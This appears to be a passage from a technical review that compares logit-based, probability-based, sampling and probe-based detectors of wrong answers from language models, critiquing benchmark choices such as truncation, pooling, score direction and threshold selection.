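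Exact matching can also count a reasoning model's unfinished response as a wrong answer. Ding and colleagues cut every response off at 1,024 tokens. Their FPR95 figures imply that the DeepSeek model based on Llama got 697 of about 1,140 MMLU questions wrong, while the ordinary Llama 3.1 model got 320 wrong. This is probably because many of the DeepSeek model's responses were cut off before they gave an answer. All the token-based scores did unusually well on the DeepSeek model, with AUROCs of 88% to 92% on MMLU. If many of its wrong answers were unfinished, the scores may mostly have been separating finished responses from unfinished ones, which a word count could also do.

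A simple control is to rank the answers by length alone. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.51 to 0.61 for this control on three sets of true and false texts. The paper's detector, a small classifier trained on the model's hidden states, reached 0.952, so length could not explain its success. But an AUROC of 0.61 from length alone would match or beat many of the scores in the main table.

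Experts wrote the correct hypotheses, and Rajwal and colleagues point out that these may read better than the alternatives. If so, both log-probability and the raw logit might be higher for hypotheses that are well written.

### Which tokens count

Luo and colleagues computed every score on the same answer tokens, but raw logits outperformed probabilities in 20 of 24 comparisons when they used the lowest token score, in ten when they used the mean, and in five when they used the highest. Someone who tried only one of these options would have drawn a confident conclusion about logits and probabilities that another option would have contradicted.

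The ranking of two answers can depend on whether their token logits are combined by mean, maximum or minimum. Suppose one answer has two tokens with logits of 20 and 14, and another has two with logits of 17 and 16. The first has the higher mean (17 against 16.5) and the higher maximum, but the second has the higher minimum.

Longer answers also tend to have a lower minimum and a higher maximum, because each extra token is another chance for an extreme value. If wrong answers contain more tokens, perhaps because they are unusual names that the model spells out in fragments, this makes the minimum better at identifying them. Length is unlikely to explain the lowest logit's whole lead, because the lowest probability has the same bias and did worse than the mean probability.

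The fairest way to compare the two kinds of score might be to use the best pooling for each, which is the lowest logit and the mean probability. The lowest logit does better in 17 of 24 comparisons and averages 68.4%, against 61.8% for the mean probability, but it does worse in all six comparisons on Natural Questions. Choosing the best of three poolings after seeing the results makes both scores look better than they should.

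Ding and colleagues score a whole response by averaging over every token, including the reasoning, so a single wrong digit in a solution of several hundred tokens barely changes the score. This may be one reason most of their AUROCs on mathematics are so low. Restricting the score to the answer tokens avoids the problem but requires a second model to find them. In a manual check, Luo and colleagues found that GPT-4o located the answer correctly in 96.6% of cases.

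### Directions and thresholds chosen after the fact

If Chatterjee and colleagues had reversed the energy score for the Llama models, its average on those models would have risen from 39.6% to 60.4%, above the 53.0% for perplexity. On Gemma 2, the same reversal would have made the score perform much worse. As with marginal energy, a developer would need labelled answers to know when to reverse the score.

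*HIDE and Seek* at least fixes in advance whether a high or low score signals a wrong answer. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, June 2026), a benchmark of 16 error detectors, may not. Its main table has more than 500 AUROCs, many within two points of 50% but none below it. If the directions had been fixed beforehand, some of the weakest detectors should have scored slightly below 50%. This suggests that the benchmark counts each score in whichever direction works better on the labelled answers, which would make useless scores look slightly useful and hide reversals like the one energy shows on Llama.

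Chatterjee and colleagues used the labels to find the threshold that best separated right and wrong answers for each model and dataset. For their own detector, the best thresholds ranged from 0.08 to 0.19. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, but a detector needs one to flag answers, and it will usually do worse on new questions than on the test answers used to choose its threshold.

The best combination of model and score in a study can also mislead. In the hypothesis study, Llama 3.2 1B with the raw logit ranked the right hypothesis first for 53.1% of papers, the highest figure. Rajwal and colleagues acknowledge that they chose it from 14 combinations after seeing the results.

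How ties are counted can matter even more. The same study asked GPT-5 to name its five most plausible hypotheses, and reports that the right one beat a wrong one in only 37.4% of pairs, which is worse than random ordering. But whenever GPT-5 left out the right hypothesis, the calculation ranked it last, behind ten others that GPT-5 had also left out. Counting those ten comparisons as ties, each worth half a win as in AUROC, raises the figure to about 57%. That is better than chance, but still worse than log-probability from much smaller models.

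### Accuracy and cost beside other methods

*OpenHalDet* includes neither an energy score nor a temperature-scaled score, so it can't show which works better. It does compare perplexity, which is based on ordinary log-probability, with methods that need more computation. The table shows its question-answering results, averaged over two Llama 3 models and two Qwen3 models, with GPT-4o mini judging whether answers were correct.

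| Method | What it needs | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA, a classifier on hidden states | Labelled answers and access to the model's internals | 78.0 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | One extra prompt | 72.7 |
| Perplexity | Token probabilities from one answer | 70.3 |
| SelfCheckGPT, which looks for contradictions between answers | Five more answers | 67.2 |
| Semantic entropy | Five sampled answers | 61.5 |
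| CCS, a direction in the hidden states found without labels | Access to the model's internals | 57.3 |

Perplexity did better than both sampling methods in the table, with a fraction of the computation. Semantic entropy did much better in the TriviaQA results described earlier, so its result here may depend on the small number of samples or other details of the set-up. Lee and colleagues also tested all the detectors in the same way and found that several fell short of their published results.

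A trained probe has a clear advantage when labels are available. In tests by Luo and colleagues, a simple probe averaged 81.8%, compared with 68.4% for the lowest logit. The probe beat every score based on logits or probabilities in all 24 combinations of model and question set, though by only 0.3 points on PopQA with one of the Mistral models. Access to hidden states does not help much without a good way of using them, as the CCS results show.

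Softmax and energy scores take almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the logits. Sampling takes more, because the model must generate several answers to each question. On the chat version of Llama 3.2 3B, a method that compared five answers took about 3.4 seconds per question, while the single-answer detector that Chatterjee and colleagues propose took 1.6 seconds. Probes also take little computation to run, and training them can be quick. Lee and colleagues needed about 35 seconds on one graphics processor to choose the best layers and train their probes on 5,000 examples. Collecting the labels takes the most effort, and a probe may need new ones for each kind of question.

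Their AUROC of 0.952 is not directly comparable with the figures above because it was measured on pairs of true and false texts, which are easier to tell apart than a model's own right and wrong answers.

### Which models the results cover

The largest model with both kinds of score is Llama 3 70B, and most of the others have between 1 and 9 billion parameters. The newest, Gemma 4 12B from June 2026, appears only in the hypothesis study, where log-probability beat the raw logit by nine points.

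There is little evidence on reasoning models. Energy did better than softmax confidence in four of the eight comparisons on the two DeepSeek models in *D2HScore*. Its average was lower (63.6% compared with 66.0%), mainly because it did badly on the model based on Qwen. On GSM8K, that model's AUROC was 63.3% with softmax confidence and 53.9% with energy. Both models are small, and the limit of 1,024 tokens is far too short for many reasoning problems.

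None of these comparisons covers a frontier model from 2026. Even for the older GPT-5, Rajwal and colleagues had to rely on prompting because its interface did not provide logits.
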